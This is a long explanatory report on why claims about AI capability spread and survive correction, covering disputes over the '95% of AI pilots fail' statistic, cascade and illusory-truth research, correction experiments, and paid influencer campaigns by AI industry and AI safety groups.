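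According to Wiblin, two of the four authors work on agent frameworks at MIT, one works on AI agents at Microsoft and the fourth founded a startup in the same field. The acknowledgements describe what NANDA builds, but Wiblin found no statement of conflicts of interest. Three days after Estrada's article, Kahn had pointed out that NANDA had an incentive to find fault with existing AI, but also noted that there was no sign this had skewed the results.

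Several critics of the figure have a stake in the opposite conclusion. Raynovich's firm, Futuriom, sells access to a database of corporate AI projects, with more than 130 case studies in which companies reported benefits. Raynovich admits the database is biased towards success, so it cannot show how common success is. Azeem Azhar, a newsletter writer, invests in AI startups, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Azeem Azhar* (2022). Wiblin works for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on the risks of advanced AI, a cause that would seem less urgent if AI did not work.

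These interests do not affect the arithmetic, which anyone can check, but some critics claimed more than it supports. The description of Wiblin's episode, 80,000 Hours' *'95% of AI Pilots Fail'* (2026), calls the statistic "100% wrong" and claims that the data point in the opposite direction. Wiblin concludes that a quarter of custom AI applications "rapidly turn a profit". But the chart counts companies, not applications, and a company could qualify by becoming more productive even if its profit did not change.

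Werbach asked NANDA to release its full data or retract the report. He added that although the report had not shown that most deployments fail, this did not mean they succeed.

### What other surveys found

The best defence of the 95% figure is that other surveys, with clearer methods, also found few companies making much money from AI. Kahn cites a 2023 finding by the consultancy Capgemini that 88% of AI pilots never reached production. S&P Global (2025) reported in October that 46% of companies had seen no "strong positive impact" from generative AI on any business objective, while 19% had seen one on most of their objectives.

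The newest evidence is similar. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on their operating profit, and that share had not grown. Most companies still reported no effect a year after the NANDA report, even though the models had improved greatly. People who concluded from the 95% figure only that AI was not yet raising most companies' profits were right.

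But 63% with no effect is well below 95% with no return, and operating profit is a demanding standard. A procurement executive in *The GenAI Divide* asked how to justify a tool that helps the company's scientists get their own tools sooner, when the benefit is several steps removed from revenue. Companies can also overstate the benefit, since managers who approved a purchase have a reason to report that it paid off.

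Averages also hide large differences between companies. In a 2026 benchmark by the consultancy BCG, companies that had at least five AI uses in operation and had achieved at least 75% of the value they expected reported more than 2.5 times as much value as their peers. This is partly true by definition, because BCG selected the leading group by how much value it had captured. A more informative difference is that leading companies spent around 14% of their AI budgets on helping staff use the tools, compared with 8% in the wider sample. This does not establish that training produced the gains, since successful companies may have more to spend on training, and BCG sells advice on such matters.

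Profit figures, like usage statistics, are only indirect evidence of what AI can do, since even a mediocre tool can pay for itself if it replaces an expensive contractor. An insurer that wants to know whether an AI agent can update claims correctly would learn more from repeated trials like those of Li, Ko and colleagues than from any company's profits.

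## Why repeated claims are believed and survive correction

Most people who cited the 95% figure had heard it from someone else. Relying on other people is usually sensible, since nobody can check every claim about AI. But a listener often sees only what others concluded, not how much evidence they had. Economists have shown how this can lead a group to a wrong answer even when everyone is honest and reasons well. Psychologists have found that repetition also makes a claim seem truer, and that correcting a claim does not always end its influence.

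### How a group settles on a wrong answer

In an information cascade, people copy earlier people's choices and ignore their own evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) sets out the standard model. It could be applied to managers who decide one after another whether to adopt an AI tool. Before any trials, the tool is equally likely to work or not. Each manager runs a private trial that gives the right answer 70% of the time, and can see what earlier managers chose but not how their trials went.

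The first manager follows the result of her own trial, so the second can infer that result from her choice. If his trial agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two trials cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Suppose the first two managers both adopt the tool. The third manager knows that the first trial went well and that the second probably did too. Together these outweigh one bad trial of her own, so she adopts the tool whatever her trial showed. The fourth manager therefore learns nothing from her choice. He reasons as she did and adopts the tool, and so does everyone after him. Two rejections start a cascade of rejections in the same way. If the first two managers disagree, their choices cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first.

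If the tool works, the first two managers both adopt it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + ½ × 0.7 × 0.3, or 59.5%. They both reject it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 + ½ × 0.3 × 0.7, or 19.5%. In the remaining 21% of cases they disagree and the process starts again with the same odds. The chance that the group eventually settles on the wrong answer is therefore 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or 24.7%. This chance is the same if the tool does not work.

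A manager who ignored everyone else would be wrong 30% of the time, and watching the others' choices lowers that only a little, however many managers have already chosen. If 101 managers shared their trial results and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. The group has enough information, but the managers' choices alone don't reveal it. For the same reason, a list of a tool's customers is less informative than a few detailed accounts of how it performed.

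Prominent people can make this worse. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of later research, uses the term "fashion leaders" for people whose private information others consider more accurate. If the first manager's trials are known to be even slightly more accurate than everyone else's, the second manager copies her whatever his own trial showed. The whole group then relies on one trial and is wrong almost 30% of the time.

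### Planting the first two voices

Now suppose the tool does not work, and its maker secretly pays the first two managers to adopt it. The third manager assumes their choices are genuine. Two genuine adoptions are about three times as likely if the tool works as if it doesn't (59.5% against 19.5%), while a bad trial is only 2.3 times as likely if the tool doesn't work as if it does (70% against 30%). The adoptions therefore outweigh even a bad trial of her own, so she adopts the tool, and everyone after her does the same. The payments raise the chance of a wrong outcome from about 25% to 100%.

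This works only if the third manager suspects nothing. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the maker planted both adopters, their adoptions count for slightly less than her own bad trial, and she rejects the tool. The drawback of suspicion is that she will also discount two honest colleagues who found a tool that works.

Cascades are fragile even without suspicion. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a little new public information can overturn one, because a thousand adoptions may rest on only two trials. In this example, one published trial, no more accurate than anyone's private one, would be enough for the next manager to follow her own evidence. The model therefore explains how a group can take up a wrong claim on little evidence, but not why the claim would survive a public correction.

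### Ten reports or one

People make a similar mistake when they count copies of a report as separate pieces of evidence. Suppose a news report doubles the odds that a claim is true. Ten reports based on independent evidence would multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024, but ten reports based on the same source would only double them.

If a report is twice as likely to appear when a claim is true as when it is false, a reader who starts at even odds should be 67% confident after seeing ten copies of it, the same as after seeing one. If she treats the copies as independent reports, her confidence rises to 99.9%. A sceptic who starts at 100 to 1 against should move only to 50 to 1 against, but if he counts each copy separately, he moves to about 10 to 1 in favour.

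An editor who checks a study before reporting it adds some evidence for its claims, while one who rewrites another outlet's article adds almost none. Repeated errors can show that an article was copied, as when a second Fortune article repeated the inflated sample sizes from the first article about the MIT report.

### Availability cascades

The managers in the model always act on what they believe, but people sometimes express opinions they do not hold. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes availability cascades, in which a belief seems more plausible as people hear it more often, which leads more people to express it. The name comes from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind.

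Kuran and Sunstein give two reasons why people go along with a widely repeated claim. Some infer that it is probably true because other people say it, while others want to stay socially acceptable. For the second reason, a chief executive who doubts the company's AI project may praise it to investors, and a teacher who finds chatbots useful may keep quiet among colleagues who dislike them. Agreement then looks stronger in public than it is in private.

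Some people start these cascades on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein call them "availability entrepreneurs", meaning activists who try to steer public discussion to advance an agenda. In a later chapter, *Controlling Availability Cascades* (2012), Kuran and Sunstein argue that cascades shape law through their effects on legislators, agencies and courts. Officials can also add to the repetition, for instance by holding a hearing about an alarming claim, which brings it another round of news coverage.

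Kuran and Sunstein's examples include the alarm over chemical waste at Love Canal in New York State and the 1989 scare over Alar, a chemical growers used on apples. They don't regard every such campaign as harmful, since some draw attention to real dangers. To limit the harmful ones, they propose giving civil servants more protection from public pressure and creating a scientific database that anyone could easily consult.

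The theory is hard to test on a single episode. People also talk more about a claim when evidence for it is growing, so a rise in coverage alone does not show that a cascade is under way. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know what people privately believe and what new evidence they have seen.

### Why repetition makes a claim seem true

Repeating a claim can make it more believable even if nobody treats the repetition as evidence. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that people process a familiar statement more easily and mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

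*The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) measured how long the effect lasts. In the study, 567 UK adults sorted 64 trivia statements by topic, without judging whether they were true. Half were false. They then rated a mixture of old and new statements from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true), immediately and again after a day, a week and a month, with different statements each time.

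| Time since first reading | Repeated statements | New statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 |
| One day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 |
| One week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 |
| One month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 |

Reading a statement once slightly raised its average truth rating, and most of that increase was gone a month later. But people see popular claims more than once. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth kept rising, with the largest increase at the second encounter.

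*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) is the largest summary of this research, covering 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, it estimates that repetition raises a statement's truth rating by an average of 0.37 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a new one about 60% of the time. The effect was only 0.17 standard deviations for news headlines, which are closer to how people encounter claims about AI.

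Repetition increased belief much less when people judged whether a statement was true on first reading it (an effect of 0.10) than when they did an unrelated task (0.42). General warnings that some statements might be false did not reduce the effect. Specific signs that a particular statement was false, such as feedback or an unreliable source, reversed it on average, so that people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones. Simple labels did not reliably reduce the effect, but only five of the 366 measurements tested them.

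Holding an opposing view offers people limited protection against the effect of repetition. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* found the effect among people who would be expected to reject the claims.

These findings may not fully apply to claims about AI. According to *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, most studies use trivia. Henderson and colleagues chose statements that their participants were unlikely to know were true or false, and warn that the results may not apply to strongly held beliefs. Many claims about AI are like trivia, since few readers know how a given model scored on a given test. But someone who expects to lose their job to AI may react differently to a claim about that job.

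### What remains after a correction

The continued influence effect is the tendency of a claim to keep influencing people's judgement after it has been corrected. In the best-known experiment, Johnson and Seifert (1994) had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said that someone had carelessly stored paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers still used the paint and gas to explain details such as the thick smoke. They did so less when the correction also offered arson as an explanation.

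Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrected claims still had a small influence on average, equivalent to a correlation of 0.05. Corrections worked less well if people had seen the claim several times, if it came from a credible source, or if the correction was delayed. A widely quoted statistic with a university's name on it may meet all three conditions.

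The fire experiment suggests that a correction should offer a replacement for the claim it removes. A reader who learns only that the 95% figure is unreliable still doesn't know how companies are doing with AI, and may fall back on the old number. A correction that includes the result of a better survey gives the reader something else to remember.

### Do people refuse to be corrected?

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) gave 1,111 US adults a table of numbers. They told some participants that the numbers came from a trial of a skin cream, and others that the same numbers described the effects of a gun law. People who were good with numbers usually read the skin-cream table correctly, but they were much more likely to read the gun-law table correctly when the right answer suited their politics.

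Corrections seem to strengthen false beliefs only rarely, although some researchers feared this "backfire effect". Wood and Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and found no backfire, even though they chose issues likely to provoke one. An apparent exception is an experiment by Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in which conservatives who read a correction about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that the weapons had existed.

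Corrections usually make factual beliefs more accurate. Porter and Wood (2021) found that fact-checks tested simultaneously in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom reduced belief in false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale. Most of the effects were still visible more than two weeks later. Carey, Guess and colleagues (2022) found that fact-checks about COVID-19 in the United States, Britain and Canada also made beliefs more accurate at first, but these gains faded faster, even when people saw fact-checks repeatedly.

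Longer and more specific corrections have produced the most durable result. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to each person's own reasons with evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction remained two months later. According to *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), the effect disappeared when researchers told the AI to persuade people without giving evidence. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes a further experiment with nearly 1,000 people, in which the conversations reduced belief whether participants thought they were talking to a human or an AI.

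Motivated reasoning should protect conspiracy theories especially well, so the results suggest that earlier corrections often failed because they did not address people's actual reasons for believing. The average reduction of 20% still leaves most of the belief in place.

### Correcting beliefs about AI

*Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) reports an experiment on correcting beliefs about automation, using 1,736 survey responses collected from advisers at German tax firms between November 2024 and April 2025. The advisers estimated what share of the core tasks in four occupations a computer could already do. A randomly chosen three-quarters of them then saw an animation that compared some or all of their estimates with figures from a German government research institute.

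| Occupation | Institute's figure | Advisers who gave a lower figure | Average rise after seeing all four figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% | 99.3% | 13.1 points |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 93.9% | 12.2 points |
| Tax adviser | 62% | 97.7% | 9.1 points |
| Auditor | 57% | 89.1% | 9.3 points |

The correction moved estimates towards the institute's figures, while the control group's estimates hardly changed. However, the advisers may have been less mistaken than the table suggests. The institute's figure for tax clerks was 100%, so any error had to be an underestimate. The figures also measure whether software, including older accounting programs as well as AI, could perform each listed task. They don't show how reliably a current AI system does the work.

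Almost all the respondents (98%) were tax advisers, and a statistical analysis found that respondents gave the new information the least weight when it concerned that occupation. This fits motivated reasoning, since few people want to hear that a computer could do most of their job. But the advisers also knew their own job best, and well-informed people should change their minds less. Brüll and colleagues cannot separate these explanations. They also asked for the new estimates right after showing the figures, so the study did not measure how long the change lasted.

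A second German study did follow firms over time. Menkhoff (2025), in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, gave randomly chosen firms information about documented productivity gains from AI and about how many firms in their industry used it. The firms came to believe AI had more potential, but were no more certain of their beliefs. A year later, these firms were more likely to have adopted AI if the person who answered the survey had a lot of authority over decisions. This suggests that some of the change in belief lasted, although the follow-up result measures adoption rather than belief.

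Accurate information does not always affect how people use AI. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants made a judgement, saw an AI system's recommendation and could then revise their answer. Researchers told some of them how accurate the system was. This improved some of their beliefs about its accuracy, but they followed its recommendations about as much as the other participants did. HIIT's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance* describes an experiment in which people did better at a task when they thought an AI was helping them, even if the researchers had told them the AI was unreliable.

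Some beliefs about AI are easier to change than others. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that one short video describing the models as companions led people to credit them with more mental capacities. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), short readings did not significantly change AI experts' views. The experts had probably seen the arguments before, and the questions were partly about priorities, which new facts don't necessarily change.

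Researchers have yet to run the most helpful experiment, which would be to show people current test results for a named AI system, ask them which tasks the system can do, and ask again several months later. A planned survey experiment with 1,500 people, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, received ethics approval from Cornell University in June 2026 but has no reported results yet.

### When a correct belief goes out of date

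Most research on corrections deals with claims that were false from the start. But claims about AI can be accurate when people learn them and wrong a few months later, like the belief in early 2026 that Claude can't solve most of the hardest FrontierMath problems.

An outdated belief behaves much like misinformation but is harder to correct. The original article contained no error, so its publisher has no reason to retract it, and people keep finding and sharing it. Readers may also remember, correctly, that the source was reliable. In Ye and colleagues' meta-analysis, repetition raised the perceived truth of true statements about as much as that of false ones, so an accurate claim probably keeps this boost after it goes out of date.

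If AI systems became able each month to do 5% of the things they still could not do, a list of their limitations that was fully correct in January would be 54% correct a year later. The true rate is unknown and must vary between tasks, but someone who updates their beliefs once a year could be wrong about a great deal without ever having believed a false report.

The cascade model can include such changes. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that when the truth can change, other people's past choices become less informative over time, so people eventually return to their own evidence. Suppose the managers in the earlier example have settled on rejecting the tool, and that, judging by their choices, there is a 75% chance it doesn't work. If there is more than a 7% chance that an update has since fixed it, a manager whose own trial goes well should trust the trial and adopt the tool.

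But the model assumes that every manager gets a trial of the tool that takes no time or money. In practice a trial takes time, and a manager who has heard that the tool fails may see no point in running one. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that people copy each other more when they have to pay for their own information. An outdated belief that AI can't do a task can therefore persist because it discourages the test that would refute it, whereas a mistaken belief that AI can do the task is more likely to lead people to use it and discover the problem.

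### Trying AI and judging the source

The cascade model also assumes that people see earlier choices accurately. *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of around 3,000 Italian firms, most of which substantially underestimated how many of their competitors used AI. Firms can't copy choices they don't know about. They may instead copy what they read about other firms, which leaves more room for news coverage and promotion to mislead them.

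People can try AI themselves, often for free and as many times as they like, but this may not protect them from hype or outdated criticism. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found that people tend to misread what they see because they expect AI to find the same things difficult as humans do. If an AI system fails at a task that is easy for people, they conclude that it must be bad at harder tasks too, and if it succeeds at a difficult task, they conclude that it can handle the easy ones.

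In one experiment, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics problem to a human or an AI system, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Humans were better at the easy problems (78% correct against 66%), while the AI was far better at the hard ones (66% against 23%). Participants then chose which to use for each type of problem. When the AI had a name and other humanlike features, only 55% made the best choice, which was humans for easy problems and the AI for hard ones, and 34% chose the AI for both. When the researchers presented the AI as a "black box", 73% made the best choice and 15% chose the AI for both.

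Earlier, Hou and colleagues found that human-sounding language in articles had little effect on opinions about AI. The two results are compatible, since humanlike features could affect what people learn from using a system without changing their general views. The experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux was also small, and the AI's success on its problems did not depend on how hard they were for people. The AI was GPT-3.5, so its scores are long out of date.

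In a field experiment, about 900 current or expecting parents saw real conversations in which a chatbot for parents had answered the wrong question. These answers were all equally useless, but some were closer to the subject than others. For example, a parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install it, or advice on baby food. Parents who saw the odder mistakes were less likely to choose a link to the chatbot afterwards (39% against 49%), even though most of its answers were highly useful.

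This may explain why examples such as a model miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry" are so persuasive. They are also easy to copy. If ten friends each try the same trick question on the same model, it will feel like ten independent trials, even though they have all tested the same weakness.

People can also protect themselves by discounting sources they distrust, but they seldom do so completely. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk to a chatbot that was trying to change their political views. A brief warning that chatbots can follow instructions to persuade, and may select their facts, reduced the change in beliefs by 48%, so about half of the effect remained even when participants had been warned.

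Naming a message's source may affect how people rate the message more than how much it influences them. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) found in a survey of 3,861 people that labelling content as AI-made lowered its perceived accuracy but had few wider effects (*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*). In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 people read arguments about four policy proposals. The arguments were about as persuasive with an AI label as with a human label or none. These labels named the author but not any paying sponsor, and readers may react more strongly to learning that someone had a financial interest in the message.

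## Paid creators and front groups

People can discount a paid message only if they know that someone paid for it. Companies, political groups and nonprofits now pay creators, also called influencers, to post about AI. Some of these posts are labelled as advertising. Others look like the creator's own opinion, although an organisation chose the subject and supplied some of the wording. Both promoters of AI and groups that warn about it do this.

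### How the money reaches a creator

In a typical political campaign, a company or a wealthy donor funds a nonprofit, sometimes through another political organisation. The nonprofit hires a marketing agency, which recruits creators and sends them talking points or a full script. The creators post in their own names. *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026) describes a fast-growing trade in which marketing firms, talent agencies and matching platforms connect creators with parties, businesses and super PACs.

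A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Nonprofits known as 501(c)(4)s, after a section of the tax code, do not have to disclose their donors, and journalists call what they spend "dark money". The public therefore usually can't tell who gave money to the nonprofit. The audience may not learn the nonprofit's name either, if the creator posts without a label or with one that omits the sponsor.

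An agency can also hire many creators at once to make a subject seem popular. Linzer and colleagues compare this to the coordinated posting that platforms usually ban when they shut down foreign influence operations. A viewer who hears the same argument from ten creators may take it for ten independent opinions, much as readers mistake copied news reports for independent ones.

### What US rules require

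The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, expects influencers to disclose commercial partnerships clearly, for example by adding "#ad" to a post. Including a label may not be enough. The newsletter *the 50m problem* describes a $50 million class action against the fashion retailer Revolve over posts by influencers it had rewarded with cash, gifts and trips. According to the complaint, some influencers buried the disclosure among many hashtags or behind a "see more" button, and others only tagged the company. The plaintiff says she paid premium prices because she took the posts for genuine recommendations.

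Political messages face much weaker rules. According to Linzer and colleagues, the FTC's guidance does not apply to political partnerships, and the FEC's usual advertising disclaimers mostly do not apply to influencers' posts. The FEC's remit is federal elections, so its rules are even less likely to cover a video about AI policy that mentions no candidate. If a software company pays a creator to say in a video that AI will double a small firm's output, and the aim is to sell subscriptions, the FTC expects a label. A policy group that paid for the same claim to influence Congress would probably face no such requirement.

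State regulators have had little effect so far. California's Fair Political Practices Commission investigated posts by influencers who did not disclose that Tom Steyer's campaign for governor had paid them, and closed the case without fines.

Platforms' own rules can discourage disclosure. TikTok bans paid political content, but campaigns hire creators to post it there anyway. A creator who labels such a post admits to breaking the rule, while one who doesn't will probably go unpunished. NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) describes a sting operation in which 35% of TikTok influencers agreed to promote midterm election candidates without disclosing the payment. The offers concerned candidates rather than AI, but the same creators could also take paid work about AI.

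Sponsors also have a reason to avoid labels where the rules let them. In a July survey by the Rainey Center, which Linzer and colleagues cite, 48% of respondents said campaigns should not be allowed to pay influencers to promote candidates, even if they disclose it. Another 18% would allow such payments, and 17% would allow them for some kinds of content. Secrecy also harms creators who took no money, because commenters now regularly accuse them of being paid.

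### Build American AI's videos

Build American AI is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that argues for federal regulation of AI instead of separate state laws. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* described it at its launch as an offshoot of the super PAC Leading the Future, and reported that the nonprofit planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring. The heads of Leading the Future promised to promote AI's benefits for workers and to challenge "misinformation" from ideological groups.

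The donors to the super PAC Leading the Future are public and include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. According to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*, FEC data show that the super PAC had given the nonprofit Build American AI $500,000 by the end of 2025. The nonprofit's other donors, if it has any, are unknown.

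*A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers to Frame Chinese AI* (Lorenz, 2026), published by WIRED in May 2026, reported that Build American AI was paying creators to spread positive messages about AI and fears about China. It offered creators $5,000 a video and supplied lines to use, and the labels on their posts did not name it. Citing the WIRED report, Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is making us anxious about AI?", 2026) adds that the offers went to TikTok creators with medium-sized followings, who could expect payment within days of posting. One of the supplied arguments was that safety regulation would make the United States lose the technology race.

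According to Huxiu, OpenAI told WIRED that it had no organisational relationship with Leading the Future and had given it no company money. This is compatible with Brockman's donation, which was personal. OpenAI's president helped fund a super PAC that in turn funded the group behind the videos, but the evidence does not show that OpenAI paid the influencers.

A label that omits the sponsor is better than none, since viewers can at least tell that they are watching an advertisement. But to judge a warning about China, they would also need to know whether an AI company, a rival of one or a government paid for it.

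The warning is mainly a forecast about competition between countries. It implies that Chinese AI is strong enough to overtake American AI, but includes no claim about which tasks either can do. Viewers might form a higher opinion of Chinese models, a lower opinion of regulation, or neither.

### A mailing list described as grassroots

Build American AI also says more than 500,000 people have signed up as its "grassroots" advocates. Transformer found that the group had gathered most of these names through online advertising. By the beginning of March, its sign-up ads had received 10 to 12 million views and cost $500,000 to $600,000, according to data from Google and Meta. Leading the Future later put the number of supporters at close to one million.

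If the ads produced all of the first 500,000 names, each name cost about $1 to $1.20, and one person signed up for every 20 to 24 views. That rate would be unusually high for an online ad, so some of the names may have come from elsewhere. For comparison, the insurers whose letters Senator Bentsen mocked in 1985 spent more than $3 on each piece of mail.

The people on the list appear to be real, but it is hard to tell what they support. Some of Build American AI's ads said that "Congress must act now" or asked viewers to back President Trump's call for a national standard on AI. A person who wants strict rules could agree with both. The group has not said in detail what the standard should contain, and the letter it drafted for supporters to send to legislators calls for removing "unnecessary regulations".

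The platforms' own data show what the ads cost, so the ads were not secret. But the word "grassroots" is misleading, and it is most likely to mislead politicians and reporters who hear the total without hearing how the group obtained it.

Transformer compares the list with Stand With Crypto, a nonprofit created by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The group graded candidates on crypto policy, organised local chapters and brought supporters to the Capitol at least four times. In Transformer's view, few of these supporters became effective organisers, but their numbers helped shift discussion from what a few executives wanted to "the crypto voter". Journalists who doubted that many such voters existed had to mention the group's contrary figures.

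Brad Carson, who dismissed Build American AI's mailing list as "vaporware", co-leads a rival organisation, Public First Action. It describes its work as a fight against "Big Tech", although its only disclosed donor is Anthropic, which was valued at $380 billion. Both organisations could count as front groups, though not well-hidden ones, since each has at least one publicly known donor. Still, a voter who knows only the "Big Tech" slogan would not guess that Anthropic is a donor. Neither the list nor the slogan includes a claim about AI capability.

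### Tracing links to Urban Legend

Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (November 2026) concludes that more than 80 influencers on X have "likely been paid" over more than a year to share articles about AI. Most of the articles took the industry's side. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, an advocacy group that campaigns on the conduct of AI companies, so it has an interest in the result, but it published its data and explained a method that others can repeat.

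The method relies on how marketing firms count clicks. An influencer posts a shortened bit.ly link that appears to lead straight to an article. The link usually sends the reader first to mycreator.studio, with a code identifying the creator and the campaign, and then almost instantly to the article. Many websites track clicks, but here an intermediary was tracking them, apparently not on behalf of the article's site. Model Republic found more than 8,000 posts whose links passed through this address, most of them about subjects other than AI.

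Several pieces of evidence connect the address to Urban Legend, a right-wing influencer marketing firm:

- In 2022, WIRED identified another web domain, exc.to, that the firm used in its campaigns. Links on that domain were already passing through mycreator.studio in 2021, including those of a creator who confirmed having a contract with Urban Legend.
- Many of the links end at pages whose addresses name "urban_legend" as the source of the visit. None name a different source without naming Urban Legend too.
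- One influencer who had shared more than 100 of the tracked links publicly invited followers to become paid influencers and gave a referral link to Urban Legend's website.

There is therefore good evidence that Urban Legend ran the tracking. The influencers were probably also paid for particular posts, but this is less certain. Under the firm's terms, archived in December 2023, creators earn fees for "conversions", such as a click, a sign-up or a donation. An influencer whose link attracted nobody might have earned nothing, and the terms could have changed since 2023. Model Republic therefore writes that the influencers were "likely" paid.

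Urban Legend's clients are even harder to identify, because the tracking code identifies a campaign but not who hired the company. Model Republic found at least two dozen AI campaigns. A post in one of them disclosed that it was an ad and mentioned Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, a senior policy adviser at Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit linked to the Trump adviser David Sacks. This suggests a connection to the nonprofit, but a different client could have promoted Schachtel's articles because it liked them.

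Several campaigns served Nvidia's interests by promoting its letter on open-weights AI (models that anyone can download), an interview with its former chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the sale of its H200 chips to China. But the chip sales were also Trump administration policy, so other people had reasons to promote them. A contract or an invoice would show who paid for the campaigns. Urban Legend declined to comment.

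Some of the articles may themselves have been advertising. Trending Politics had filed four of the five pieces it contributed under "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Another site, Upward News, sells editorial-style advertisements and published an unsigned article praising chip sales to China. Urban Legend's first link to that article appeared within two and a half hours of publication. If these articles were advertisements, anyone who followed an influencer's link to check a claim would have found more promotion.

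Most of the posts carried no disclosure, and few seem to have made capability claims. Their most common themes were chip policy and attacks on Anthropic and OpenAI for being "woke", a complaint about how a model answers political questions rather than how well it performs tasks. Three of the promoted articles took a cautious or pro-safety position on AI, which fits Model Republic's description of a firm that runs sometimes conflicting campaigns for a wide range of clients.

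Other outlets kept Model Republic's caution in their summaries but dropped it from their headlines. *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (Radauskas, 2026) uses "allegedly" only in its summary, and *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export* (Udinmwen, 2026) uses "reportedly" in its summary. A preview of the second article says the campaign reached 14 million followers, but this may overstate its audience because some people follow several of the influencers and X does not show every post to every follower.

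### ControlAI's sponsored videos

Organisations that warn about AI also pay creators for publicity. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, says on its website, *Superintelligent AI*, that top experts consider AI an extinction risk comparable to nuclear war. It wants governments to ban the development of superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that ControlAI's own YouTube videos from 2025 and 2026 had received just over 8,000 views in total by April 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator received 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored received 1.8 million. The group's founder, Andrea Miotti, said creators help close "a massive awareness gap" because so many people get their information from them.

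The SciShow episode credited ControlAI, so viewers could find out who was paying and look up its aims. But a credit does not show whether the presenter agrees with the sponsor. Hank Green, who made the episode, told the newspaper that he takes several views of AI seriously but leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He said he wanted to show viewers a range of opinions, and pointed to unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype and with a co-author of a book predicting human extinction.

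ControlAI's central message is a forecast about AI capability, because AI can cause human extinction only if future systems become able to overpower people or to help someone else do so. Nobody can check this forecast against today's test scores, so it does not count as a misperception even if it turns out to be wrong. One title the newspaper cites from these collaborations, "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", makes the forecast sound like a present danger with an easy remedy.

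Each side can also cite experts. The Philadelphia Inquirer says most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species, though it gives no survey figures. ControlAI refers to "top" experts and does not say the danger is imminent. Both statements could be true, but a viewer who hears only one will misjudge how much experts agree.

### Creator grants and ordinary faces

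The Future of Life Institute (FLI), another AI safety nonprofit, gives grants to creators. By April 2026 its digital media accelerator, which began in 2025, had supported 30 projects, and FLI planned to spend $100,000 a month, according to the application form. Some videos backed by safety groups are about possible catastrophes, while others explain how researchers measure AI's progress or describe existing systems behaving unexpectedly. The last two kinds make claims about present capability, which viewers can compare with published measurements.

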